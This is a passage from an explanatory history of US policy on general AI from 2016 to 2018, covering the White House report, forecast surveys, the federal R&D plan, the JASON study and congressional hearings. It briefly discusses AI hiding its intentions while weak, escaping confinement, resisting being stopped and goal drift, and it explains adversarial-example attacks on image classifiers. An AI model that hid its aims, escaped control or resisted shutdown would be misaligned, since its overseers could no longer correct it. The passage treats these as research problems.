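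This gives a reason for the fourth premise, which the officials had left unstated. Waiting is safe if the warning comes early enough to prepare. Obama assumed that it would, and that another generation could do the preparing. If a machine hid its intentions while it was weak, as Bostrom feared, the most important warning would come too late. Despite its concerns, MIRI called the White House report "very promising" and its recommendations on general AI reasonable.

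### Milestones and monitoring

If the government was going to wait for a warning, it needed to know what one would look like. Officials asked researchers at the workshops and related meetings how to recognise that general AI might be approaching. The National Science and Technology Council sorted the answers into three kinds of milestone:

- **Broader tasks.** Narrow systems would gradually take on a wider range of less structured work. An example would be a robot as capable as a person at all routine housecleaning.
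- **Fewer methods.** Researchers would find a single method for jobs that had previously needed several different ones.
- **Specific technical advances.** The most common example was transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned to new tasks. A model trained to translate English into Spanish might then learn much faster to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

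These answers reflect different theories of how general AI would come about, so it made sense to watch for all three, but they are imprecise. The officials did not say how many jobs a single method had to cover before it counted. The housecleaning robot would need dexterity as well as intelligence, but the official definition of general AI did not require dexterity. In 2022, six years after the report, a single program, ChatGPT, could translate between many languages, write verse and produce working code. This was arguably at least a partial success on the second and third kinds of milestone. The officials had not said what the government should do once a milestone was reached.

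The officials also wanted better forecasts and acknowledged that existing ones were poor. They cited a review that found technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin flip. Another review, of 95 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, found that most forecasters expected general AI within 20 years. These findings are a good reason to distrust confident predictions, including the 20-year forecast in the officials' own cover letter.

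The officials' main suggestion was to survey experts repeatedly, because a change in opinion can be informative even if no single predicted date is reliable. They also suggested forecasting tournaments, such as prediction markets, in which people make money from accurate predictions and so have a reason to update them often. Such markets are better suited to milestones a year or two away than to general AI itself, since few people will tie up their money until 2040. The officials also noted that trends in patents and scientific publications could often help predict new technology.

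Under recommendation 10 of the report, the subcommittee should follow developments in AI, report regularly to senior officials, especially on milestones, and revise the list of milestones as knowledge advances. It should also consider reporting to the public when appropriate. Recommendation 11 is for the government to monitor AI in other countries. Recommendation 12 is for companies to tell the government about their general progress, including whether they are likely to reach a milestone soon.

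These proposals put the report at step 3 on the scale of commitment. It recommends a specific body to do the monitoring, but provides no money and sets no deadline. It did set a deadline of the end of 2016 for a further study of AI and jobs, which the White House published that December. The monitoring of milestones had very little time to start before a new administration, with no obligation to continue it, took office in January 2017. Officials could do most of this reporting in private, so the public record is weak evidence of how much of it took place.

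### The 20-year forecast

The cover letter calls it "very unlikely" that machines would show broad intelligence equal to or greater than a person's within 20 years, or by October 2036. Later in the report, the National Science and Technology Council cites a survey in which half the respondents thought human-level general AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040. The two dates are only about four years apart, a very short time for the odds to rise from very unlikely to even.

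Müller and Bostrom reported the survey in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In late 2012 and 2013 they wrote to about 550 people and received 170 replies. They asked when there would be a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Among the 29 respondents drawn from a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI, the medians were 2024, 2050 and 2070.

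The survey did not ask about 2036, but a straight line between the 10 and 50 percent dates gives a rough answer. For all respondents it is

10 + 40 × (2036 − 2022) / (2040 − 2022) ≈ 41 percent.

For the most cited authors it is

10 + 40 × (2036 − 2024) / (2050 − 2024) ≈ 28 percent.

Most people would not call either figure very unlikely. The method is crude, because the real curve may not be straight and each median may come from a different person. The means fit the officials' view better, since the mean date for a 10 percent chance was exactly 2036 and one chance in ten might count as "very unlikely". But a few people who chose dates centuries away raised the means, so the medians are a better guide to typical opinion.

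The officials had better reasons to discount the survey. It asked about AI that could do most professions as well as a typical person, which is easier than matching people across the full range of cognitive tasks, as the report's definition of general AI required. Respondents should therefore have expected general AI somewhat later. The sample was also unbalanced. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that the largest group of respondents, 72 of the 170, had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, and that this group was the most willing to reply. The group's median date for an even chance was 2040, compared with 2048 to 2050 in the other three groups.

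Opponents of the idea may have chosen not to respond. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. Two came from the group of most cited authors and gave earlier dates than were typical of that group. The third came from the group at a conference on the philosophy of AI, and its date for an even chance was 55 years later than that group's median. Three answers are too few to prove much either way. Müller and Bostrom said they wanted to measure opinion, not make well-founded predictions.

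All this could justify an estimate below 28 percent, but it does not explain how the officials reached "very unlikely". They gave no probability or calculation of their own, and the cover letter was much more confident than the survey they quoted.

### How the forecast stands in late 2026

Private researchers have since repeatedly run the kind of survey the officials wanted. The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a Californian research group, and began with the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues that gave a median of 2061. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on a Hungarian financial news site, AI Impacts published its fourth round in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. It analysed answers from 1,580 respondents who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They gave machines an even chance of doing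 every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042.

| Survey | Year of answers | What machines must do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, all respondents | 2012–13 | Most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| Müller and Bostrom, most cited authors | 2013 | The same | 2050 |
| AI Impacts | 2016 | Every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| AI Impacts | 2022 | The same | 2059 |
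| AI Impacts | 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | 2024 | The same | 2042 |

The date for an even chance moved 19 years earlier in eight years, with the biggest jump between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT became popular. It is now close to the 2040 that officials quoted in 2016, although the AI Impacts definition is more demanding. It is also only six years after the officials' 20-year period ends, so probably few researchers in this sample would call general AI by 2036 very unlikely.

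However, the wording of the question greatly affects the answer. When AI Impacts asked when machines could automate every occupation, the date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. It is hard to see how both dates could be right, and according to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey could not fully explain the difference either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, also warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. On the other hand, only about 10 percent of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to, were probably underrepresented.

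People at those companies tend to expect faster progress. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, found that 91 percent of the company's staff and 39 percent of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of American workers. These are not forecasts of general AI. Anthropic's staff may know more than outsiders about what is coming, but they also chose to work at a company that expects rapid progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is bolder still. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists the group's November 2026 update under the title "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

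Other forecasts still suggest that general AI is decades away. The AI Impacts date for the automation of every occupation is 2098, more than 70 years from now. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts known as LEAP, and asked them about AI's effects on society by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the median expert predicted AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century". That would be a very large change, but it does not require general AI, so the prediction doesn't show when general AI will arrive.

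Some of the panel's results also need careful reading. *Introducing LEAP*, an online discussion of the panel, includes a reader's comment on a question about progress by 2030. The average expert predicted that 23 percent of the panel would choose a "rapid" scenario as the closest match to the state of AI. The institute first presented this guess about colleagues' opinions as the probability of the scenario itself, and later changed the wording.

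The officials' forecast has not failed, since half of its 20 years remain, but most AI researchers no longer seem to share it. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, describes a poll of 103 AI researchers that the publication Cybernews carried out between 1 and 9 October 2026. About 22 percent (23 people) said that general AI already existed, and another 24 percent expected it within two years, but 52 percent thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small and may not be typical of the field.

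Part of this dispute is about the definition. Cybernews asked about a system that could perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. The National Science and Technology Council's 2016 definition required the full range of intellectual tasks. A system that writes good software, legal briefs and chemistry papers but cannot reliably manage a small office for a month might meet the Cybernews definition, though it would fail the Council's.

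## US research goals: the 2016 R&D plan and the Pentagon's JASON study

The Obama administration thought general AI should have little effect on current policy, but it wanted federal agencies to fund research towards it. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), published alongside the White House report, made general AI a long-term goal and included a short paragraph on keeping self-improving systems safe. Three months later, scientists advising the Pentagon recommended only a modest programme on general AI and dismissed the idea that it threatened humanity.

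### General AI as a federal research goal

A task force of officials from research and security agencies wrote the plan between June and October 2016. Its chairs were Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny, director of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The task force was told to concentrate on research that companies were unlikely to fund. The plan has seven strategies, which cover long-term research, cooperation between people and machines, ethics and law, safety and security, shared data, standards, and the supply of researchers.

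The 2016 plan discusses general AI under Strategy 1, on long-term research. The task force described the goal as systems with the flexibility and versatility of human intelligence in a broad range of domains, including language, reasoning, creativity and planning. It classed AlphaGo and IBM's quiz-playing program Watson as narrow AI, whereas a general system would transfer knowledge between domains. The task force wrote that most researchers thought such systems were decades away, and that building them would take a long, sustained effort.

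The task force justified long-term funding mainly by pointing out that the foundations of the World Wide Web and deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress in AI, dated from the 1960s and took more than 30 years to yield benefits. It also divided the history of AI into waves. In the first, programmers wrote the rules by hand, and in the second, machines learned from data. A possible third wave, just beginning, would produce systems that could explain their results and generalise to a wider range of tasks.

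Two other subjects in Strategy 1 bear on general AI. Under "human-like AI", the task force noted that a Go master has played only a few thousand games, whereas a person would need hundreds of years to play as many as AlphaGo did in training. Under theory, it admitted that researchers did not really know what AI algorithms could and could not do, or how far human-like solutions were possible.

The task force treated general AI as the field's natural goal and did not discuss whether the government should want it. The only reasons it gave were those for leading the world in AI generally. Its assumption that companies would not pay for this kind of research was already doubtful, since DeepMind, founded in 2010, and OpenAI, founded in December 2015, both aimed to build general AI. Private companies have since become the main funders of this research.

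### The paragraph on long-term safety

Strategy 4, on safety and security, starts with four reasons why AI systems are hard to make safe:

- **Complex and uncertain environments.** A system may meet conditions that its designers never considered, because there are too many to test.
- **Emergent behaviour.** If a system goes on learning after its release, its later behaviour may be difficult to predict.
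- **Goal misspecification.** People find it hard to translate what they want into computer instructions, so the programmed goal may differ from the intended one.
- **Human–machine interaction.** People respond to a system in different ways, and this can affect how safe it is.

The task force drew this list from a March 2015 Pentagon presentation on autonomous systems, which suggests that at least some military engineers already saw goal misspecification as an ordinary design problem.

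For further reading, the task force cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the research priorities attached to the open letter of January 2015. It also cited an article by the computer scientists Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz on rising concerns about AI, and a survey, entirely about long-term risk, in which Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy review possible responses to catastrophic risk from AGI.

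The strategy then covers explainability, trust, verification, security against attack and, finally, "long-term AI safety and value-alignment", which gets two sentences. In the first, the task force wrote that AI systems might eventually become capable of recursive self-improvement. The second lists four lines of research that would help keep such systems safe.

**Self-monitoring** would address gradual drift by checking whether a system still behaves consistently with its designers' original goals. If each new version had a 99 percent chance of keeping the previous version's goals, the chance of the goals surviving 100 rounds of changes would be 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. A monitor could catch the drift early if the system could not also rewrite the monitor.

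Confinement would keep a system from escaping while people evaluate it. Testers have to observe the system to find out whether it is dangerous, but any channel that lets them do so may also let the system influence them. For example, a system with no network connection could still give its testers bad advice.

**Value learning** would let a system infer what its users want, because nobody can write down all their wishes in advance. Suppose a household robot's software gives even odds to two possibilities, that its owner cares more about quiet or more about clean floors. An owner who prefers quiet would switch off the vacuum cleaner during 80 percent of phone calls, and one who prefers clean floors during 20 percent. If she switches it off during two calls in a row, the probability that she prefers quiet rises from 50 percent to

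0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 94 percent.

The result is only as accurate as the assumed 80 and 20 percent. If she switched it off because she kept tripping over the cord, the robot would end up with a confident but wrong estimate.

**Value frameworks that provably resist self-modification** would prevent drift instead of detecting it. A mathematical proof would guarantee that the values stay the same however much the rest of the software changes, even if the values are bad. This is probably the hardest of the four. According to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A machine that accepted only formal proofs would therefore have trouble showing that a successor using the same logic could be trusted.

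Value learning is the only one of the four topics proposed to the White House by Nick Bostrom's institute that the list includes. The list omits interruptibility, which would remove a system's incentive to resist being stopped. The task force's closest remark, under "trust", is that users should be able to recover control of a system when they want to. The paragraph also covers only systems that modify themselves, although a very capable system could do harm with a badly chosen goal that never changed.

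The plan does not identify who wrote which passage. Matheny had published a paper in 2007 on reducing the risk of human extinction, which may help explain why the plan covered the subject.

The paragraph came with no budget, responsible agency or deadline. The $1.1 billion cited earlier in the plan is what the government spent on all unclassified AI research in 2015, before the plan existed. In its covering letter of 13 October, the National Science and Technology Council told agencies that they would continue to follow their own priorities, within their own missions and budgets, so an agency could ignore the paragraph and still comply with the plan.

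The plan's final recommendations were just as open-ended. The task force wanted agencies to develop a framework for carrying out the plan, said that funding programmes "may need to be established", and suggested a permanent working group on AI research. The plan therefore reaches step 3 on the scale of commitment, like the White House report, but is much more specific about which research on control the government should support.

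### What became of the paragraph

The Trump administration kept the 2016 R&D plan. In September 2018 officials asked the public whether any of its seven strategies needed to be revised or replaced, and received nearly 50 responses. The new version, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), reports that nobody asked for a strategy to be removed. Officials listed fairness, transparency, data, the workforce and partnerships with companies among the common themes in the responses, but not long-term safety.

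The 2019 version is mostly the 2016 text. Officials put a shaded box of new material at the start of each strategy, above the 2016 wording, and added an eighth strategy on partnerships with industry. The paragraph on long-term safety therefore survived unchanged, under a new box about "robust and trustworthy" systems. Its survival is weak evidence that the administration supported it, because officials kept almost everything and warned readers that some of the original details might be out of date.

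Officials gave general AI itself more attention. The new box for Strategy 1 twice mentions the goal of "general-purpose AI", meaning a system with human flexibility across a broad range of domains. (The term has since acquired the looser sense described in the first section.) They wrote that the government had to keep funding fundamental research to reach this goal. They also called understanding human intelligence a grand challenge that needed large investments in shared resources, citing the submission from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (Gil 2018, in *AI RFI Responses*). They restated the goal of building general AI in new words but did not change the research on controlling it.

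The government did act on the recommendation about coordination. By 2019 it had a committee of agency heads to set priorities, a subcommittee to carry them out, and a working group of programme managers and technical experts. The working group also reports the government's total AI research spending each year in a supplement to the president's budget.

It is harder to tell whether any money went to the four lines of research. NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal computing research, described the results of the first three years in its *2016–2019 Progress Report*. The report sorts projects by strategy and then by sector, with details for each agency. It therefore groups any work on self-modifying systems with explainability, cybersecurity and the rest of Strategy 4, so it is a poor guide to spending on the four lines. NITRD's summary stresses the breadth of federal research and its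 breakthroughs, and does not mention general AI.

The Biden administration's May 2023 update kept the eight strategies and added a ninth, on international collaboration. Officials listed existential risk from artificial general intelligence, whether it arose through self-modifying AI or by other means, among the remaining long-term risks. Both earlier versions had been less direct about the danger. The 2016 task force had cited a survey on this subject in a footnote but had not mentioned extinction in its own text.

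In April 2025 the second Trump administration asked for comments on a replacement plan, with an emphasis on research that companies would not fund. That July, its AI Action Plan recommended that the new research plan give priority to interpretability, control and robustness, and proposed a programme on these subjects led by the Pentagon's DARPA. The 2016 paragraph had not named an agency for research on control. But the stated reason was that people poorly understood how existing systems worked, which made them hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake, rather than anything to do with general AI.

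### What the Pentagon asked JASON

That concern about military use goes back at least to a study the Pentagon commissioned in 2016 from JASON, a group of independent scientists, mostly academics, who have advised the US government on technical questions since 1960. The report, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (JASON, 2017), came out in January 2017 and covered only unclassified basic research.

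When the Pentagon's research office ordered the JASON study, its officials wrote in the statement of work that existing robots did reasonably well in narrow, structured settings but poorly in the open, uncertain environments that mattered most to the Defense Department. To build versatile machines, they wrote, "we must develop the science base for general machine intelligence". They then asked four questions.

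| What the Pentagon asked | What JASON answered |
|---|---|
| Have researchers made the breakthroughs needed for a general intelligence to acquire and organise knowledge? | Generally, no. Progress was enormous but still came one domain at a time. |
| Can they build elements of general intelligence that reason, plan and solve problems in large, uncertain and partly unknown settings? | Deep learning worked in some such settings, above all self-driving cars in cities, but without any elements of general intelligence. |
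| Do they understand human social thinking well enough to build systems that users trust, and that represent users' goals and plans? | No on trust. There was considerable potential for representing goals and plans. |
| In view of the open letter on AI, can people trust such systems to perform correctly, and check that they are secure and under control? | Methods for checking them were immature, and the department could help to improve them. |

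The fourth question suggests that officials understood the open letter as a request for better engineering.

Seventeen people briefed JASON in June and July 2016. Seven of their talks had general or human-level intelligence in the title, including one by Stuart Russell, who had warned about AI alongside Stephen Hawking. A senior scientist at the Air Force Research Laboratory gave another, on the lab's "QuEST" for artificial general intelligence. The Pentagon's project manager had called his talk "JASON Study on Artificial General Intelligence". JASON's scientists still wrote mostly about deep learning, because they thought most of the progress was there.

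JASON described AGI as a small research area within AI, known to the public mainly for its ambitious goal. It found that AGI was "at most a small part" of what made AI relevant to defence. The Pentagon's strategy at the time relied on machines that reacted faster than people, helped them make decisions, or worked with them in combat, none of which depended on AGI. JASON therefore recommended that the Pentagon keep its AGI portfolio "modest" and give significant support to systems that assist people.

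JASON also objected to the word "autonomous", which it thought confused the public. The word can describe a free agent that sets its own goals, or a machine that automatically follows complicated rules. The Pentagon's weapons were autonomous only in the second sense, and JASON insisted that they were not even a small step towards the first. The distinction was useful in 2017, but it is less clear for a system that receives a broad objective and works out the intermediate goals for itself.

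JASON's report technically belongs at step 3 because it accepts some research on general AI, recommending a modest portfolio. That placement reflects how the scale is defined more than JASON's position, since JASON advised the Pentagon to do less than it had in mind.

### "At best uninformed"

JASON wrote that the supposed existential threats from AI seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. It said these threats did not fit the areas of AI that were advancing fastest, and came from dire predictions about AGI alone.

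JASON offered little evidence for this claim and cited no survey of computer scientists. Its main authority was the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a project based at Stanford, whose panel of prominent researchers had found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. But the panel considered the period up to 2030. People who shared Bostrom's worry could agree with its finding, since most of them expected superintelligence after 2030 and wanted to prepare in the meantime.

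The scientists also wrote that the open letter had cautioned against dire consequences, then cited warnings from Hawking and Elon Musk. This made the letter sound more alarming than it was. Many of the people who signed it were AI researchers who knew their field.

JASON's answer to the Pentagon's fourth question also gives reason to doubt its confidence. If nobody had a mature way to check that an image classifier would behave as intended, nobody could be sure that a far more capable system would. JASON could fairly reply that no such system was in sight, which is a good reason to put other work first but doesn't show that the fear was uninformed.

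### Why deep learning was hard to trust

The most useful chapter of JASON's study covers what engineers call the "ilities", which are reliability, maintainability, verifiability and similar properties that a buyer of weapons needs. JASON found deep learning weak on these properties and thought the weakness might be inherent to the method.

A neural network consists of many simple units. Each one multiplies its inputs x by weights w, adds the results together with a constant b, and passes on a function of the total:

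z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the right answers for a large set of examples. Large networks have millions or billions of weights. Two networks trained for the same job, but on different data or on the same data in a different order, will have different weights and will probably give different outputs in unusual cases. Engineers can't tell from the weights what a network will do, and they can't test every possible input.

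JASON's example was an experiment by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. A neural network classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7 percent confidence. The researchers then added a faint pattern that looked like random noise but was calculated from the network. A person would still easily recognize the panda, but the network now classified the picture as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence.

The formula shows how such small changes can have such a large effect. A colour picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of 3 million numbers. Suppose that every weight has a size of 0.01, and that an attacker shifts each number by 0.007 in whichever direction raises z. The total rises by

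3,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.007 = 210.

If the shifts went in random directions instead, most would cancel out, and z would typically change by only

√3,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.007 ≈ 0.12.

Ordinary noise is therefore almost harmless, but carefully chosen noise can overwhelm the network. An engineer who tested the system only on naturally blurry photographs would probably miss the problem.

JASON accepted that such mistakes might be tolerable in a commercial product, but doubted that they would be in a weapon. It used the software researcher Mary Shaw's scheme, in which a technology begins as a craft, becomes a commercial product, and then develops into professional engineering based on science. JASON placed deep learning early in the second stage. It wanted the Pentagon to support a discipline of AI engineering, test systems well outside the conditions it expected, and consider using neural networks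 as components of larger systems, in which more conventional software would supervise them.

The last idea resembles the self-monitoring in the federal research plan, although JASON was thinking of target recognition and the task force was thinking of machines that rewrite themselves. Following JASON's advice would have led the government to fund some of the research that people worried about superintelligence wanted, even if it did not share their worry.

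### The "only modestly" claim in late 2026

JASON also forecast that the technologies behind the boom in AI "may impact AGI only modestly". It saw an AI revolution under way but no sign of a corresponding one in AGI.

JASON's assessment was a reasonable description of AI in January 2017. JASON had good reason to be cautious, because people had repeatedly mistaken success at a hard task for general intelligence. In 1997 the *New York Times* had suggested that a computer able to beat a Go champion would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as the real thing. AlphaGo later beat a Go champion without having any general ability.

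Whether the forecast was wrong depends on what "AGI" means. JASON defined it as a research area, which in 2016 included people trying to design the parts of a mind, such as memory and planning, and fit them together. Deep learning did little for their work and advanced largely without it. But for most readers, and for the Pentagon, the important question was whether deep learning would bring machines closer to general ability, and the forecast was wrong about that.

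JASON's own report describes the method that later proved it wrong. A short passage on networks with memory explains how to train one on language. Engineers feed the network a sentence word by word and train it to output the next word at each step. Its internal state comes to represent all the words so far, and can be used to translate the sentence or answer questions about it.

OpenAI used the same training task, predicting the next word, for GPT-2 in 2019 and for the first stage of training ChatGPT. Both used a newer type of network that Google researchers described in June 2017. The task is much broader than it looks, because predicting the next word of a chemistry paper takes some chemistry and predicting the next line of a program takes some programming. With enough text and computing power, a single network learned to do many kinds of tasks, whereas JASON had assumed that progress would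 continue one domain at a time.

JASON also proposed a test, using a photograph of a street scene with an accordion player. It observed that no machine of the day could discuss whether one of the passers-by would put money in his tip bag. JASON thought this might require general intelligence, but added that deep learning might manage it with a large enough record of human activity. This forecast was more careful and more accurate than the one in its introduction. Commercial systems have been able to discuss such photographs since about 2023.

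There is still a case for JASON's view. Many researchers, including those in the Cybernews poll, expect general AI to need a fundamental breakthrough, so deep learning may turn out to be insufficient. But deep learning could be insufficient for general AI and still advance it more than "only modestly". AI researchers also now expect machines to outperform people at every task much sooner than they expected in 2016, and that shift is hard to explain without deep learning.

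JASON was too pessimistic about general uses of deep learning but too optimistic about one narrow use, self-driving cars, which it said were limited less by technology than by policy. The first driverless taxi service open to the general public didn't start until late 2020, in Phoenix, and it spread slowly from there. JASON was right that cutting-edge research would increasingly need large organisations with huge amounts of data and computing power.

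### Defence programmes after JASON

DARPA announced its "AI Next" campaign in September 2018, with plans to spend about $2 billion over several years on new and existing programmes. The National Science and Technology Council described the campaign's main areas as robustness and reliability, security, lower demands for power and data, and a new generation of algorithms, including ones for explanation and common sense. The first two are close to what JASON had asked for, but JASON's report may not have influenced them, since the weaknesses they address were already well known.

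Common sense is the area closest to general AI. When DARPA announced its Machine Common Sense programme in October 2018, it described the lack of common sense as perhaps the main barrier between narrow systems and the more general, human-like ones that researchers hoped to build. Part of the programme aimed to reproduce what an 18-month-old knows about objects and people. An earlier programme, Lifelong Learning Machines, was meant to develop systems that could keep learning new tasks without forgetting old ones.

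In 2018, DARPA was therefore funding work on some components of general AI, but not a project to build it. The main areas of AI Next did not include confining dangerous systems or preserving their goals. The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, set up in June 2018 to get AI into use quickly, did more practical work, starting with tasks such as predicting when helicopter parts would fail.

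The Pentagon eventually got its most general AI systems from companies. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. JASON had argued that the department needed a strong research programme of its own to be a "smart buyer" of AI. This advice matters more when the product is general and the seller knows far more about it than the customer.

Congress brought general AI back onto the defence agenda. The National Security Commission on AI, created in 2018, addressed part of the subject. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including systems that approach or reach general intelligence.

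## Congress, California and the Trump administration, 2016–2018

Congress heard a good deal about general AI between 2016 and 2018 but passed no law on it. A House hearing focused on it and a Senate bill defined it, but the defence act that Congress passed in 2018 did not mention it. California's legislature endorsed a set of principles on superintelligence in a non-binding resolution. The Trump White House concentrated on research, jobs and reducing regulation.

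### The Senate hearing of November 2016

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired a hearing titled "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence" on 30 November 2016, three weeks after Trump's election. His office's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* calls it the first congressional hearing devoted solely to AI. Brad Sherman had asked his questions in 2003 at a hearing on nanotechnology. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016) lists five witnesses: Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon, a cancer geneticist, a NASA scientist, and Greg Brockman, chief technology officer of OpenAI, then a non-profit less than a year old.

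Brockman wrote in *Statement of Greg Brockman*, "We're moving from an era of narrow AI systems to general ones." He meant systems that would combine several abilities, solve many tasks and improvise when they ran into trouble. This is weaker than a machine equal to a person, and close to what people now call general-purpose AI. In that sense he was right, and fairly early. He also reminded the senators that advanced AI had seemed imminent for decades.

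Brockman therefore wanted the government to measure progress so it could tell real advances from hype. One method was public contests, such as DARPA's 2004 race for driverless cars over 150 miles of desert, in which the best car covered seven miles. Three years later, six of eleven teams finished a harder course with city streets. Brockman thought general systems would need new tests, because a fixed set of questions cannot measure a machine whose actions change its surroundings. He also asked officials to forecast the field's progress and supported the White House's plan to track it with help from companies. He warned against making safety an afterthought, as the internet's designers had done with security. His statement did not mention extinction or loss of control.

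The senators had other concerns and seemed particularly interested in removing barriers to innovation, according to the Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016). Route Fifty (2016) quoted Cruz on the need for the United States to "remain a global leader" as China and others invested, and The Register (2016) described senators pressing the witnesses on how to stay ahead. Bill Nelson, a Florida Democrat, asked what to do if a whole occupation suddenly disappeared. Inverse reported that he cited Elon Musk on jobs, but not Musk's warnings about human survival.

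### The House hearing of June 2018

Two subcommittees of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology held a hearing on 26 June 2018 that addressed AGI much more directly. According to the committee's *Hearing Charter* (2018), the purpose was to understand the difference between narrow and general intelligence, and to examine research on AGI and its "game-changing potential and implications".

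Barbara Comstock, a Virginia Republican, opened the hearing. According to its record, *Artificial Intelligence: With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2018), she said AGI was decades away but asked whether people might one day lose control of machines they had made. She called the idea far-fetched but worth discussing, and said her constituents cared more about privacy, cybersecurity and jobs. She later asked the witnesses about education.

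Brockman was back, and this time he did mean AGI, in OpenAI's sense of the term. He argued that AGI might arrive sooner than most people expected, mainly because of how much computing power developers were using. OpenAI had found that the amount behind the largest training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, for a total increase of 300,000 times. That is about 18.2 doublings, which take

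18.2 × 3.5 ≈ 64 months.

Brockman put the doubling time under Moore's law, the traditional rate of progress in computer chips, at 18 months. At that rate, computing power would have grown only about 12-fold (2^(64/18)) over the same period. He expected the faster trend to last at least another five years, which would multiply computing power by a further factor of about 145,000 (2^(60/3.5)).

The computing power used to train AI systems grew far faster than Moore's law, but much more slowly than Brockman had predicted. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, later estimated that it grew by a factor of four to five each year, or between 1,000 and 3,100 over five years.

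Brockman's argument also depended on the premise that more computing power would make systems more general. He pointed out that the same technique, the neural network, now worked for images, speech, translation and games. But engineers still trained a separate network for each job, which was JASON's reason for thinking that AGI had barely advanced. Brockman's best evidence was a network that had learned by reading 7,000 books, but he mentioned it only in passing, and no member asked about it. The network was the first GPT, the ancestor of ChatGPT, and OpenAI had released it two weeks earlier.

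Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, told members that general AI was unlikely to be fully achieved "for decades if at all". Daniel Lipinski, an Illinois Democrat, asked Persons and Brockman why they differed. Brockman replied that the growth in computing made confident forecasts impossible for the next five years. He said AGI might not come soon, but nobody could rule it out. Persons answered that the problems were extremely complex, and that human intelligence was hard to mimic when nobody had properly defined it.

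Persons's first point was reasonable, and Brockman had no direct answer to it. His second point is weaker than it sounds, because a machine could take over most paid work before anyone agreed on what intelligence was. The two positions are compatible, since an event can be unlikely and still impossible to rule out. The real disagreement was over how much the government should do about an unlikely event. Lipinski had to use his remaining time to ask about jobs.

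Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, asked whether the "doomsday" scenarios deserved concern. Brockman said they did, citing malicious users, technology that nobody had built safely, and systems whose owners or values people might not like. Persons wanted members to look at actual risks in each industry and not be led by science fiction. The third witness, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, responded later, when asked about diversity. She said her own doomsday scenario was waking up in 20 years to find that a narrow group of people still built and led AI.

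Brockman's written testimony, which the U.S. House of Representatives printed with the transcript, went further than his spoken remarks. He warned that a military race towards AGI would pressure countries to deploy it before checking that it was safe, and that a good outcome became less likely as the climate grew more hostile. Nobody asked him about this, but Randy Weber, a Texas Republican, asked whether losing dominance in AI would put the United States in "a really bad spot", and all three witnesses said yes. Brockman's answer was consistent with his warning, but fear of losing dominance would create the pressure he was worried about.

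He recommended to Congress that the government measure progress in AI and lay the groundwork for international coordination. He thought measurement would help with coordination, because officials measuring AI in different countries would want to compare their methods. He told Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, that no new agency was necessary because existing ones such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could do the work. In November 2023 the government set up an institute within NIST to test advanced AI, though the release of ChatGPT a year earlier is a more likely cause than the hearing five years earlier.

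### A definition in a bill

Before that hearing, on 12 December 2017, three senators and two representatives introduced the FUTURE of AI Act, according to the Office of Senator Maria Cantwell's *Cantwell, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill to Further Understand and Promote Development* (2017). The bill, the U.S. Senate's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017), would have written into law a definition of artificial general intelligence as a "notional future" system with apparently intelligent behaviour at least as advanced as a person's "across the range of cognitive, emotional, and social behaviors".

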